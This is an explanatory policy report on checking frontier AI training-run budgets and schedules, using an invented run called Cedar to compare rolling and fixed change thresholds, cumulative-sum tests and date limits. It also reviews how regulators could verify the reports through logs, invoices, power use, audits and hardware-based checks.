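A known risk is that the developer may extend later training, a decision it will make by 1 August. An extension could add $60 million and 0.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and would leave no time for final tests unless the release date moved.

The compute figures come from logged H100-hours, the chips' rated 16-bit speed and measured utilisation of 40%. Costs are calculated at an assumed rental price of $2.85 per chip-hour. The totals exclude staff, earlier experiments and the cost of serving customers. The method has not changed since the original baseline.

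## Do change thresholds catch gradual budget growth?

A change threshold catches gradual growth if the overseer measures from the original baseline. Measuring from the previous report instead can let steady growth continue indefinitely without an exception report. In the invented run Cedar, the estimated cost rose 8% by April, from $1 billion to $1.08 billion, and a further 11% by July, to $1.20 billion. Neither increase reached the 15% threshold, so the developer would have filed no exception report under a rolling comparison of quarterly estimates. But the total increase from the original $1 billion passed 15% in June.

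### Rolling and fixed comparisons

Suppose an estimate grows by a fraction g in every reporting period, and an exception report is due when growth reaches θ. A rolling comparison measures each estimate against the previous one, so the measured growth is always g. If g is below θ, no report is ever due, however large the estimate becomes.

With a fixed baseline, the growth accumulates. After n periods the estimate is (1 + g)^n times the original, so a report comes due after this many periods, rounded up:

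n = ln(1 + θ) ÷ ln(1 + g)

The table applies both rules to some invented growth rates.

| Growth per period | 15% over previous report | 15% over original baseline | 30% over original baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Never | Period 8 | Period 14 |
| 5% | Never | Period 3 | Period 6 |
| 10% | Never | Period 2 | Period 3 |
| 14% | Never | Period 2 | Period 3 |
| 20% | Period 1 | Period 1 | Period 2 |

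If a cost estimate grows 14% per period, it is 29.96% over the original baseline after two periods and 48% over after three. If the periods are years, an overseer with a 30% limit would wait an extra year for a report because the second estimate falls 0.04 percentage points short of the limit. The developer would report much sooner if it had to file as soon as its estimate passed the limit rather than at the next fixed date.

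Growth of 2% a quarter takes two years to reach a 15% limit, which is longer than a typical training run. That isn't a serious gap, because a run that finishes before reaching the limit has grown by less than 15%. With a fixed baseline, unreported growth can never exceed the threshold itself. With a rolling comparison, the maximum depends on how often the developer reports:

| Reports per year | Growth in a year that a 15% rolling limit can miss |
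|---|---|
| 1 | Just under 15% |
| 4 | Just under 75% |
| 12 | Just under 435% |

A rolling limit, which compares each report with the previous one, gets weaker as reports become more frequent. Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold yearly growth in frontier training compute works out at 14.4% a month. A plan that grew at that rate would stay under a 15% month-on-month limit all year, but by the second month it would pass a 15% limit measured from the original baseline.

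Epoch AI's figure, though, describes growth from one model to the next, which neither kind of comparison within a single run would detect. Epoch estimates that xAI used about 15 times as much compute for Grok-3 as for Grok-2. If xAI had planned Grok-3 at that size and kept to the plan, the run would have shown no growth against its own baseline. To detect growth between runs, an overseer has to compare the original baselines of successive runs.

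A fixed baseline also gives developers a reason to inflate their first estimate. A developer that expects to spend $1 billion but files an estimate of $1.3 billion can spend almost $1.5 billion before it passes a 15% limit. A second trigger for falls in the estimate would catch some of this padding, because a run that cost the expected $1 billion would end up 23% below the filed baseline.

The baseline is useful only while the developer still has to report against it. Under the U.S. Code, the Pentagon could stop including a weapon in the Selected Acquisition Report once it had made 90% of the planned spending or received 90% of the units. Pretraining makes up 90% of Cedar's planned compute. If an AI overseer copied this rule, Cedar's developer could stop reporting when pretraining ended and then extend the reinforcement learning without reporting it.

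### What a company total hides

Suppose a company's total spending on computing rises from 100 units one year to 110 the next. Spending on its largest run doubles from 20 units to 40, while its other computing spending falls from 80 to 70. The total has risen by only 10%, so a 15% threshold for changes in total spending would not catch the doubling.

If other spending stays the same, a run that makes up a share s of the total has to grow by θ ÷ s for the total to reach a change threshold of θ. With a 15% threshold, a run that makes up 20% of the total has to grow by 75%, and one that makes up 5% has to quadruple. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI's final training runs together accounted for 9.6% of its research and development compute spending in 2024, so spending on those runs would have had to grow by 156% to reach the same threshold.

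In a fast-growing company, a limit on the total has the opposite problem of triggering too many reports. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs in the second quarter of 2026 were 300% higher than a year earlier, an average increase of 41% a quarter. A 15% limit on the quarterly total would probably have required a report almost every time, whether or not any run had exceeded its plan, and officials would soon have started ignoring the reports.

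A company's purchase commitments show growth earlier than its spending does. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's minimum commitments for computing, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $265.6 billion by the middle of 2026. Anthropic links its recent figures to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. An overseer could therefore see a large expansion coming a year before the chips were running, but wouldn't know which models the company would train on them.

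Another weakness of annual totals is that a run can start and end between two reports. If a five-month run is equally likely to start at any time of year, it has a 42% chance of being in progress on the date of an annual report. With quarterly reports, at least one would always fall during the run. To measure growth during a run, the overseer needs at least two reports before it ends. Two reports are guaranteed to fall within the run only if it lasts at least twice as long as the interval between reports, so a 90-day run would need a report every 45 days.

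### When prices change

Even a separate budget for each run can hide growth in compute if it is stated only in money. Suppose a developer raises its spending on a run by 10% while the price of each operation falls by 30%. Compute then rises by 57%, because 1.10 ÷ 0.70 = 1.57. A 15% threshold for changes in cost would not detect this.

Chip rents moved by that much in 2026. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian news article, cites figures from Ornn Data, a price tracker. The rent for an Nvidia H100 fell to about 23% below its January level during the first quarter, and by October was 54% above it. A developer with a baseline set at January prices could have bought 49% more computing than planned at the low point before its costs exceeded the baseline by 15%. In October, it would have had to shrink the run by a quarter to stay under the same limit.

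The exact rise is uncertain. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, which uses the same provider's data, reports a 35% increase for the H100. The Russian article gives 9% to 143% as the rise since January across several chips, but *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* says this range compares actual rents with what they would have been under normal depreciation. One of the two articles probably misreports the source. Either figure for the H100 would push an unchanged run far past a 15% cost limit. A different index also rose over the year, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *AI* (2026).

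The overseer can remove most of this effect by asking the developer to calculate both estimates at the price in the original baseline, much as the Nunn-McCurdy limits exclude inflation. Cedar's report does this with its fixed price of $2.85 per chip-hour. A separate limit on compute would then rarely give a different result from the limit on cost, unless utilisation changed.

### OpenAI's spending plan through 2030

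No developer publishes successive budgets for one training run, but the press reported three figures in 2026 for OpenAI's planned spending on computing through 2030. In February, the figure was about $600 billion, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI targets $600 billion in compute spend through 2030*, which cites Reuters. In July, Quartz (2026) reported about $750 billion, citing the Wall Street Journal. In September, the Financial Times reported about $856 billion from a company presentation, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026).

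Suppose an overseer had received these three figures as reports, with the first as the original baseline:

| New figure | Growth over previous figure | Growth over $600 billion | 15% rolling limit | 30% limit on original baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $750 billion | 25% | 25% | Report due | No report |
| $856 billion | 14% | 43% | No report | Report due |

Each rule would have caught one step and missed the other. If the overseer had accepted $750 billion as a new baseline, only the limit on the original baseline would have caught the second step. The rolling rule would have caught the first step partly because the figures were months apart. If OpenAI had reported monthly and the plan had grown evenly from $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July, each step would have been about 7%, and a 15% rolling limit would not have caught any of them.

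The three figures may not measure the same thing. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, points out that the February figure was for compute and the last one for computing power and infrastructure, so a change in definition could explain part of the 43% increase. The 14% step from $750 billion to $856 billion is even less certain. OpenAI prepared the presentation in July, the same month the press reported $750 billion, so the two figures could be different measures of one plan. OODAloop (2026) describes the $750 billion as cloud spending, a narrower category than all computing and infrastructure. If that is right, the 14% step may not be growth.

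Whether a limit on growth triggers a report also depends on the baseline. Futurism describes the $600 billion target as less than half of OpenAI's original commitment of $1.4 trillion. Measured from $1.4 trillion, the plan for $856 billion is a 39% cut, and a limit on growth would not have triggered a report at any stage. But Liang and Kuo, in *OpenAI's spending cut is not what it seems*, argued that the alarm over the lower target was largely misplaced. The $1.4 trillion and the $600 billion probably covered different things, which would make the larger figure a poor baseline.

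An overseer who monitored OpenAI's forecast cash burn instead would have seen a 9% improvement while the company's computing plan was growing. The forecast for 2026 to 2030 fell from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July. Stan explains that partners finance much of the construction, so spending can rise while OpenAI's own cash burn falls.

The five-year total can also hide a sharp rise in one year. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that cash burn for 2026 is on track to be roughly 80% above an earlier figure, which implies that figure was about $25 billion. The extra $20 billion would raise the five-year forecast by only 7% if the later years stayed the same.

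These are all company-wide plans that cover the cost of serving customers as well as training, so none is the budget of a single run. A 15% rise in the $856 billion plan would be $128 billion, enough to pay for 128 runs at Cedar's originally planned cost.

### Measurement error and false alarms

The arithmetic so far assumes that every estimate is exact. Suppose each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 15%, so that about two-thirds of estimates fall within 15% of the true figure. The difference between two such estimates has a standard deviation of about 21% (15% × √2), so a run that hasn't grown will appear to have grown by 15% or more in about a quarter of comparisons.

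The next table gives the chance of a false alarm for several sizes of error, and the chance that a 15% limit misses real growth of 20%. It assumes the errors are normally distributed on a proportional scale.

| Error in each estimate (one standard deviation) | False alarm when the run hasn't grown | Miss when it has grown by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Almost never | 7% |
| 5% | 2% | 27% |
| 10% | 16% | 38% |
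| 15% | 25% | 42% |

With errors of 15%, a 15% limit misses growth like Cedar's almost as often as it detects it. The overseer could reduce false alarms to one comparison in 20 by raising the limit to about 42%, but would then miss most real growth of 20%. To keep a 15% limit with no more than one false alarm in 20 comparisons, the developer needs estimates with a standard error of about 6%. The European Commission's 30% tolerance for compute estimates is much looser than this.

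Repeated comparisons make false alarms more likely. With errors of 15%, four quarterly comparisons against one original baseline have a 53% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Some of this risk comes from error in the baseline itself, because if the first estimate was too low, every later one will look like growth.

A developer's errors are unlikely to be independent, which makes false alarms less likely. A constant bias cancels when two estimates are compared, as long as the developer keeps the same method. If errors in successive estimates have a correlation of 0.9, the chance of a false alarm falls from about 25% to 2%, even though each estimate is as inaccurate as before.

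Estimates also improve as a run proceeds, because less of the total has to be forecast. By 30 June, Cedar's developer had spent $0.72 billion of an expected $1.20 billion. A 15% error in the remaining $0.48 billion would be $72 million, or 6% of the expected total.

Changing the method of pricing chip-hours brings the bias back. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median in a sample of advertised rates was $3.53. Cedar's original plan of 351 million chip-hours would cost $962 million at the first rate and $1.24 billion at the second. A developer that switched from the first to the second would report 29% growth in a run that hadn't changed. The reverse switch could hide an overrun of more than 20%. The developer should therefore recalculate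 the original baseline whenever it changes its method, and show the old figure beside the new one.

How many false alarms an overseer can accept depends on what happens after each one. A critical Nunn-McCurdy breach can end a weapons programme, so a false alarm would be very damaging. If an exception report on a training run leads only to a phone call asking for an explanation, a low threshold is reasonable even if it causes some false alarms.

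### Adding up small excesses

A limit applied to each new figure separately can miss gradual growth because it doesn't take earlier figures into account. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page introduced an alternative, the cumulative-sum test, to help factories detect when a production process had started to go wrong. The test adds up small excesses and signals a problem when their total is too large to be chance.

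An overseer could apply the test to the chip-hours a run uses each week, compared with the plan. It needs an allowance, which is the excess to ignore, and a limit, which is the total that triggers an alarm. Each week the overseer takes the percentage by which use exceeded the plan, subtracts the allowance, and adds the result to the running total. If the total would fall below zero, it returns to zero:

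new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this week's excess − allowance)

The allowance is usually half the excess that the overseer wants to detect. In this invented example, that is a lasting excess of 5%, so the allowance is 2.5. The limit is 15.

| Week | Use compared with plan | After subtracting 2.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3% | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −4% | −6.5 | 0 |
| 3 | +6% | +3.5 | 3.5 |
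| 4 | +8% | +5.5 | 9.0 |
| 5 | +2% | −0.5 | 8.5 |
| 6 | +9% | +6.5 | 15.0 (alarm) |

No single week comes near a 15% excess, but the running total reaches the limit in week six. The total returns to zero in week two, so the developer cannot use an early saving to offset a later excess. Otherwise, a run far under plan in its first month could exceed the plan for weeks before the total became positive.

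A lower limit detects growth sooner but causes more false alarms. Suppose that use varies randomly from week to week with a standard deviation of 5% of the plan, because of faults and repairs. A standard approximation gives these averages:

| Limit | Time between false alarms, one run | Time between false alarms, 20 runs | Delay in detecting a lasting 5% excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 119 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
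| 20 | 338 weeks | 17 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 25 | 938 weeks | 47 weeks | 10 weeks |

A rule that flags only single weeks at least 15% over plan would produce a false alarm about once in 741 weeks and take an average of 44 weeks to detect the lasting 5% excess. The cumulative-sum test with a limit of 25 produces fewer false alarms and detects the excess more than four times as fast.

The delays in the table depend on how often reports arrive. With monthly reports instead of weekly ones, a delay of six to ten reports would last six to ten months, and many runs would end before the alarm. The test therefore suits automatic logs of chip use better than formal filings.

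It would also have missed Cedar's growth until 31 July, the original end date. The original plan was to do 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP of pretraining in 153 days, and the July plan was 5.4 × 10^26 in 184 days, both about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP a day. The developer made the run bigger by making it longer, so weekly chip use would have matched the plan until the original end date. The estimated total passed its 15% limit on 14 June, almost seven weeks earlier, because it included the work the developer had decided to do next as well as the work already logged.

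If the developer had added chips and kept the original dates, the growth would have appeared in the logs within weeks, even without an updated estimate. The cumulative-sum test is also useful for a model that a developer trains continuously, because there may be no final total to estimate.

### Limits on dates

Six months is 5% of a ten-year weapons programme but longer than many training runs. The table compares a six-month limit with a limit of 15% of the planned length.

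| Activity | Planned length | Six months as a share of that | 15% of planned length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons programme | 10 years | 5% | 18 months |
| Cedar, all training | 245 days | 75% | 37 days |
| Cedar, pretraining | 153 days | 120% | 23 days |
| Short run | 90 days | 203% | 14 days |

Scaling the weapons limit to Cedar's pretraining would give a limit of five per cent, or about eight days, which is too strict. Ordinary hardware faults can delay a run as long as Cedar's by up to two weeks, so an eight-day limit would produce many reports about such faults unless the developer had allowed for them in its first schedule. A limit of about three or four weeks would ignore most routine faults and still detect the delay in Cedar's pretraining.

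Delays can accumulate in small steps, just as costs can. Cedar's pretraining slipped by 15 days in the first quarter and 16 in the second. A 30-day rolling limit would not detect either slip, but a 30-day limit on the original date would detect the total of 31. Delays don't compound, so the formula is simpler than the one for costs. If a date slips by d days in each period and the limit is D days, a report is due after D ÷ d periods, rounded up. A date that slips five days a month reaches a 30-day limit in six months.

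In an extreme case, the developer moves the end date back by seven days every week, so the run is always four weeks from completion. A rolling limit of 15 days would never require a report, while a 30-day limit measured from the original date would require one in the fifth week. A reader of full weekly reports would probably become suspicious sooner, since the time remaining wouldn't have changed.

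Even a fixed limit on each date can miss a shrinking interval between two dates. By April, Cedar's time for final tests had fallen from 45 days to 30. The overseer could set a limit on the interval, for example by requiring a report whenever the time for final tests falls below 35 days. Cedar's developer would then have had to file a report in April, two months before the cost limit required one.

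Monitoring also needs a trigger for an early finish. Suppose Cedar's developer keeps the original plan but doubles the number of chips halfway through pretraining, and this doubles the training speed. The second half takes about 38 days instead of 76, and pretraining ends on 23 June instead of 31 July. Total compute is unchanged, and so is the cost if the developer rents the extra chips at the same price. Limits on cost growth, compute growth and delay would therefore not detect the change. If later training also happened 38 days earlier, the finished model would be ready on 23 September, while testers might be expecting it on 31 October.

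The limit for moving a date earlier should probably be tighter than the limit for delaying it. A month's delay gives testers more time if the release date moves too, but moving the date a month earlier may leave them without staff or equipment ready. An overseer might require a report when a date moves 14 days earlier or 30 days later than the original baseline.

The developer would also have to report the new date when it sets that date. In this example, it added the chips in mid-May, more than five weeks before pretraining ended. A rule that required a report only at the milestone itself would eliminate those weeks of notice.

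## How can a reported budget or schedule be checked?

A cost and schedule report contains both records and forecasts. For the invented run Cedar, the amount already spent is a record, which an overseer can compare with bills and computer logs. The rest of the estimated total is a forecast. An overseer can check whether the developer filed the same forecast that its own managers were using, but nobody can prove in advance that the forecast is right.

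Governments have had little practice checking reported budgets or schedules. The EU, the US and the UK have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, and none has an independent technical way to verify them (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

### What an overseer can compare a report with

| Evidence | Run's size | Run's dates | Company total |
|---|---|---|---|
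| Developer's workload logs | Yes, if each job is linked to a run | Yes | Yes, if the logs cover every chip |
| Cloud suppliers' records and invoices | Upper limit | Dates of the rental | Only for chips from that supplier |
| Chip inventory | No | No | Upper limit |
| Data-centre power use | Roughly, if the run has the site to itself | Roughly, on the same condition | Roughly |
| Audited accounts | No | No | Yes, in money |
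| Statements by staff | Approximately | Yes | Sometimes |

**Logs and inventories.** Logs are the best evidence of a run's size, but the developer keeps them. Lifland points out that an audit has to establish both that the chips the auditor can see did what the company claims and that there are no others. If a company with 400,000 chips kept perfect logs for only 90% of them, the other 40,000 could do two-thirds of the work of Cedar, which needs about 60,000 chips on average. An auditor therefore needs an inventory, based on purchase and rental records, to check that the logs are complete.

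In the log that Dean and Larsen propose, a model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning count as internal use of a model, separate from other research jobs. Even with a complete log, an auditor adding up Cedar's later training would have to collect entries from both categories.

**Invoices.** A supplier's bill comes from outside the developer, but it may cover far more than one run. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter from the advisory firm Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Anthropic's two largest computing deals, with Google and Amazon, appear in those companies' filings only as part of larger totals. SpaceX's prospectus does list a separate agreement, at $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two clusters. Cedar's original budget averages $125 million a month, a tenth of that amount, and the bill wouldn't change if the run took over chips from other work.

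The supplier may not be independent either. Hindustan Times reports that Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and compete with it. A developer might reasonably object to a competitor confirming its training schedule.

**Power.** Large training runs draw a lot of power for weeks at a time. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, Cedar would use about 2 million kilowatt-hours a day. A meter at a site used only for Cedar would show roughly when the run started and stopped. But power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often such readings would produce false alarms.

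**Accounts.** Audited accounts can confirm a company's total spending, which helps in checking whether the reported costs of its runs and other activities add up to that total. They are published too late and with too little detail to confirm anything about Cedar. US rules also don't require an audit of half-year figures, such as those in Anthropic's prospectus.

If managers approve a bigger run, engineers and finance staff can report it before any extra chip-hours appear in a log. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute, if the penalties for lying were harsh. It still favors auditors with as much access as privileged employees. One employee may know only part of a plan, so an overseer would also want documents.

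### Checking the forecast

An auditor can check a reported budget or schedule against the developer's internal records. Extending a run creates such records because the developer has to approve a budget, reserve chips and tell the teams that will use the finished model. If Cedar's managers approved a $1.20 billion plan in June and the July report still gave $1.08 billion, an auditor who read the approval would find the difference at once.

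Outside evaluators working inside the companies could read such documents as part of their job. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026) explains that the first step in Dario Amodei's September proposal was to give evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access to a company's systems and training processes. According to the blogger Zvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has since announced that it is allowing at least some form of this. An evaluator inside Anthropic could have confirmed that pretraining was due to start in November.

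A forecast can be wrong even if the developer made it honestly. When a run ends, the overseer can compare the final figures with each earlier forecast. If a developer's first three estimates were all 20% too low, it may not have lied, but the overseer has reason to question the fourth more closely.

### The Joint Research Centre's methods

In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues suggest checking runs that a developer has declared by comparing the hardware and architecture estimates of training compute. They say the regulator should treat it as evidence of non-compliance if the two estimates differ by more than a factor of ten or don't match other information from the developer. The regulator could then request the figures behind each estimate, as the AI Act already allows.

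The limit is set at a factor of ten because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. This check might catch a developer that hides a very large run below an entry threshold, but it cannot detect a 15% overrun. Cedar's developer could report 5 × 10^26 FLOP by one method and 40 × 10^26 by the other, a factor of eight, without reaching the limit.

The comparison is more sensitive if the overseer repeats it. Suppose Cedar's hardware estimate is 1.3 times its architecture estimate in April and 1.6 times in July. Both gaps are within the normal range, but the ratio has risen by 23% in three months. Either the run's efficiency has changed or one of the estimates is missing something, and the developer should be able to say which.

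Erben and colleagues suggest a third estimate, based on energy use. By 30 June, Cedar should have used about 253 million chip-hours, or 354 gigawatt-hours at 1.4 kilowatts per chip. A meter reading of 425 gigawatt-hours would imply 20% more chip-hours than reported, unless each chip drew more power than assumed.

All these figures come from the developer, so a company that falsified them consistently would pass the check. The study acknowledges this and says that direct verification would require access to the hardware. Its other method for declared runs is to ask cloud suppliers, which already record how many chips a customer uses and how they are connected. Those records give an upper limit on a run's size, because the customer may have used some of the chips for something else. The records are less independent when the supplier and the developer are closely linked, and incomplete when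 the customer uses several suppliers.

About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, which also creates a legal difficulty. Erben and colleagues therefore consider a voluntary version, in which developers ask their suppliers for the data and submit it as proof. This would suit budget reports well, since an honest developer could settle a dispute quickly.

For runs that nobody has declared, the study discusses:

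- requiring cloud suppliers to identify customers with access to large amounts of compute
- mapping large clusters from public announcements, owners' reports and chip sales, with satellite images and other intelligence as a last resort
- protecting employees who report violations, which an EU directive already does to some extent
- inferring a model's training compute from its test scores

A map of clusters shows who could carry out a large run, and the overseer can ask each owner that hasn't reported such a run how it is using its chips. The revoked 2023 US executive order would have supplied much of this map. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued for data-centre transparency in a July 2026 report. But a cluster report gives capacity, which stays the same when a run grows by lasting longer, as Cedar did. Of the four methods, only whistleblower protection is likely to reveal that a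 run has exceeded its budget.

### Would an error of 6% be small enough?

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method, in which a company logs its work and an auditor checks the published shares, isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. Companies would have strong reasons to cheat if their competitors were also supposed to be slowing down. Dean and Larsen argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even then.

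The 6% is based on their own analysis of at least seven ways to defeat the audit and of possible defences. It is a projection for a scheme that was still a proposal in November 2026, and there appears to be no published test of the scheme on a company's real records. A trial in which one team tried to hide work and another tried to find it would be more convincing.

Even if the 6% figure is right, it may be too large for a budget threshold, because the scheme measures how a whole company divides its compute. A hypothetical company with the equivalent of 400,000 H100s has about 2.6 billion chip-hours available over the nine months that Cedar now takes, and 6% of that is about 158 million. Cedar's entire growth was about 70 million chip-hours. An audit could therefore meet the 6% standard and still miss an overrun more than twice as large as Cedar's.

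The same error in the figure for a single run would be much less serious. If a developer understated Cedar's use by the full 6%, the run could grow by about 22% before its reported growth reached 15% (1.15 ÷ 0.94 = 1.22). An overseer could allow for this by setting the limit at 8%, which would trigger a report before true growth passed 15%, but honest developers would then have to report more often.

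An auditor's certificate should state whether its margin of error applies to a single run or to the whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels to standardise what different audits can conclude. It recommends the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An overseer could similarly specify how accurately an auditor must confirm each figure in a budget report.

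### Hardware-based checks

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that can be verified now or in the near future. Ansari's survey of 20 hardware-level mechanisms suggests that some methods are ready or nearly ready for use when the developer cooperates, but that those that would work against a developer determined to cheat are not there yet.

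| Check | Readiness, according to Ansari | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | Deployable now | Miss a company's own chips and work spread over several suppliers |
| Software that recognises training jobs | Deployable now with cooperative companies | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate evasion |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for rough detection | Can't identify AI training without other evidence |
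| Meters built into chips | Needs research and development | No working prototypes |

The software in the second row has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. It uses signs such as power use, network traffic and how busy the chips are. It could help an auditor find training jobs that a developer had recorded as something else, but it wouldn't show whether a job belonged to Cedar or to another run.

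A meter on each chip would count operations directly, and one design would add less than 1% to the area of an H100. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against tampering. New meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If development had begun when the paper appeared in April 2026, the meters would be in general use between late 2031 and spring 2034.

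Other designs record the traffic between chips without changing the chips themselves. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes network taps that capture evidence of the work a cluster has done. The developer keeps this evidence and gives the verifier only signed hashes, which are short codes calculated from it. If the developer changed the evidence, it would no longer match its code. The verifier picks entries at random, and a secure computer that both parties trust checks them and discloses only the result they agreed to share.

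Random checks can find misreporting that would not be visible in a company's total. Cedar's extra 70 million chip-hours are about 2.7% of the invented company's compute. If its developer recorded all of them falsely and a verifier checked 100 of the company's chip-hours at random, there would be about a 93% chance of picking at least one false entry, though the verifier would still have to recognise it as false.

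This system isn't ready to support penalties. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a forum post about the design, says the system needs tests to identify what causes false positives, and an agreed procedure for deciding whether a discrepancy is an error or a deception. Current trials are also small. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, a vendor's project plan, describes a demonstrator with 16 H100s, while Cedar uses about 3,700 times as many chips. Testers would try to defeat the demonstrator's checks and publish the results.

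Checks on models in use are further along but have a similar weakness. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that 15 of 20 such checks already have a commercial technical basis, though this holds only if the company running the model cooperates.

### How a truthful-looking report can mislead

A report can be misleading even if every chip-hour in it is real. For example, the developer may have recorded some of a run's work under another category. Dean and Larsen warn that this can happen without deliberate deception. If a company is trying to keep one figure low, its staff may put every job whose category is unclear under a different one.

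The usual accounting check is reconciliation. The figures for all runs, other research, customer service and idle chips must add up to the total in the chip inventory, so work removed from one line must appear in another. A broad definition of the run also makes it harder to record a project's work elsewhere. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* recommends such a definition, which counts all of a project's cost and compute.

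Work can also move to another company. The AI Futures Project gives the example of an outside firm that generates training data or runs a model's practice attempts, then sends back the results. In consolidated financial accounts, a parent company includes its subsidiaries' figures in its own. A report on a training run could similarly include work done for the run by contractors and partners, regardless of who owns the chips.

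Deals between related companies need separate disclosure because the prices may differ from market prices. If a chip supplier that owns shares in Cedar's developer gave it a 20% discount, the developer could train with 25% more compute for the same money. National Law Review's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures in Focus* (2026) advises companies to explain deals in which one company invests in another that then buys its products. An overseer of training runs would also want the chip-hours and their price, since the total bill wouldn't show the extra compute.

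Costs can also be recorded in the wrong period. If Cedar's developer counted a $50 million bill for June's computing when it arrived in July, the June report would show $0.67 billion spent instead of $0.72 billion. Accountants avoid this by recording a cost when the work happens, whatever the date of the bill, and auditors test the entries just before and after the period's end. Cumulative totals limit the effect of such errors, because a cost left out of one report has to appear in a later one.

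An estimate of 14.9% growth is suspicious if the limit is 15%, but one such figure doesn't prove that the developer manipulated the estimate. The developer may really have cut the run to stay under the limit, as the Marine Corps did with its helicopters. A pattern across several reports is better evidence. If estimates close to the limit were equally likely to fall just below or just above it, the chance of six in a row falling below would be 1 in 64. The overseer could also ask for low, central and high estimates, and audit some reports that fall below the limit, so that staying under it doesn't guarantee that a developer avoids an audit.

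These checks work only if there is a penalty for false figures. Securities law penalizes some false statements to investors. David Woodcock, enforcement director of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said on 30 October that "enforcement will be present" where companies' AI disclosures fall short. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is subject to the Securities Act of 1933, which makes a company liable for material falsehoods in such a document. But an error about one run may not be material to investors, so an AI overseer would need its own penalty for false reports.

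### Confidentiality, staff and cost

A competitor could estimate from Cedar's report how large the next model will be and when to expect it. Investors could trade on a delay, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which clusters to target. An overseer that received such reports from every leading developer would also be an attractive target.

The monitoring body could reduce the damage from a leak by collecting less information. The quarterly report needs only totals, dates and reasons for changes. The code, datasets and detailed logs can stay with the developer, where an auditor can inspect them. Signed hashes would let the auditor confirm later that nobody had altered those records.

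Confidential filing also avoids a competition-law problem. Holland & Knight warns that agreements between AI companies to slow development could count as illegal limits on competition. Reporting a schedule separately to a government is different from agreeing on one with a competitor, but publishing every company's future release dates could help them coordinate.

Checking the reports would take about three full-time officials if the 15 companies that the Commerce Department had in mind in 2024 each filed one report a quarter and each report took two weeks to check. The harder part would be finding people who understand both accounting and large training runs. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for rapid growth in the number of auditors, credible oversight of them and clear liability rules. Without that oversight, a developer could choose an auditor that asked few questions.

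Some people worry more about how a government would use the information. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues support more government capacity and faster work on verification technology, but oppose creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused. A budget report could give officials a pretext to harass a company they disliked. Rules that set in advance which figures trigger an inquiry and limit how officials may use the reports would reduce that risk.

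The extra work for developers depends mostly on how often they are audited. They already log jobs and pay bills, so linking each job to a run should add little work, but a full audit would take time from engineers who are busy with the run. The overseer could check every report against summary records and choose one run in five at random for a full audit. A developer that misreported three runs would then have a 49% chance of a full audit on at least one of them.
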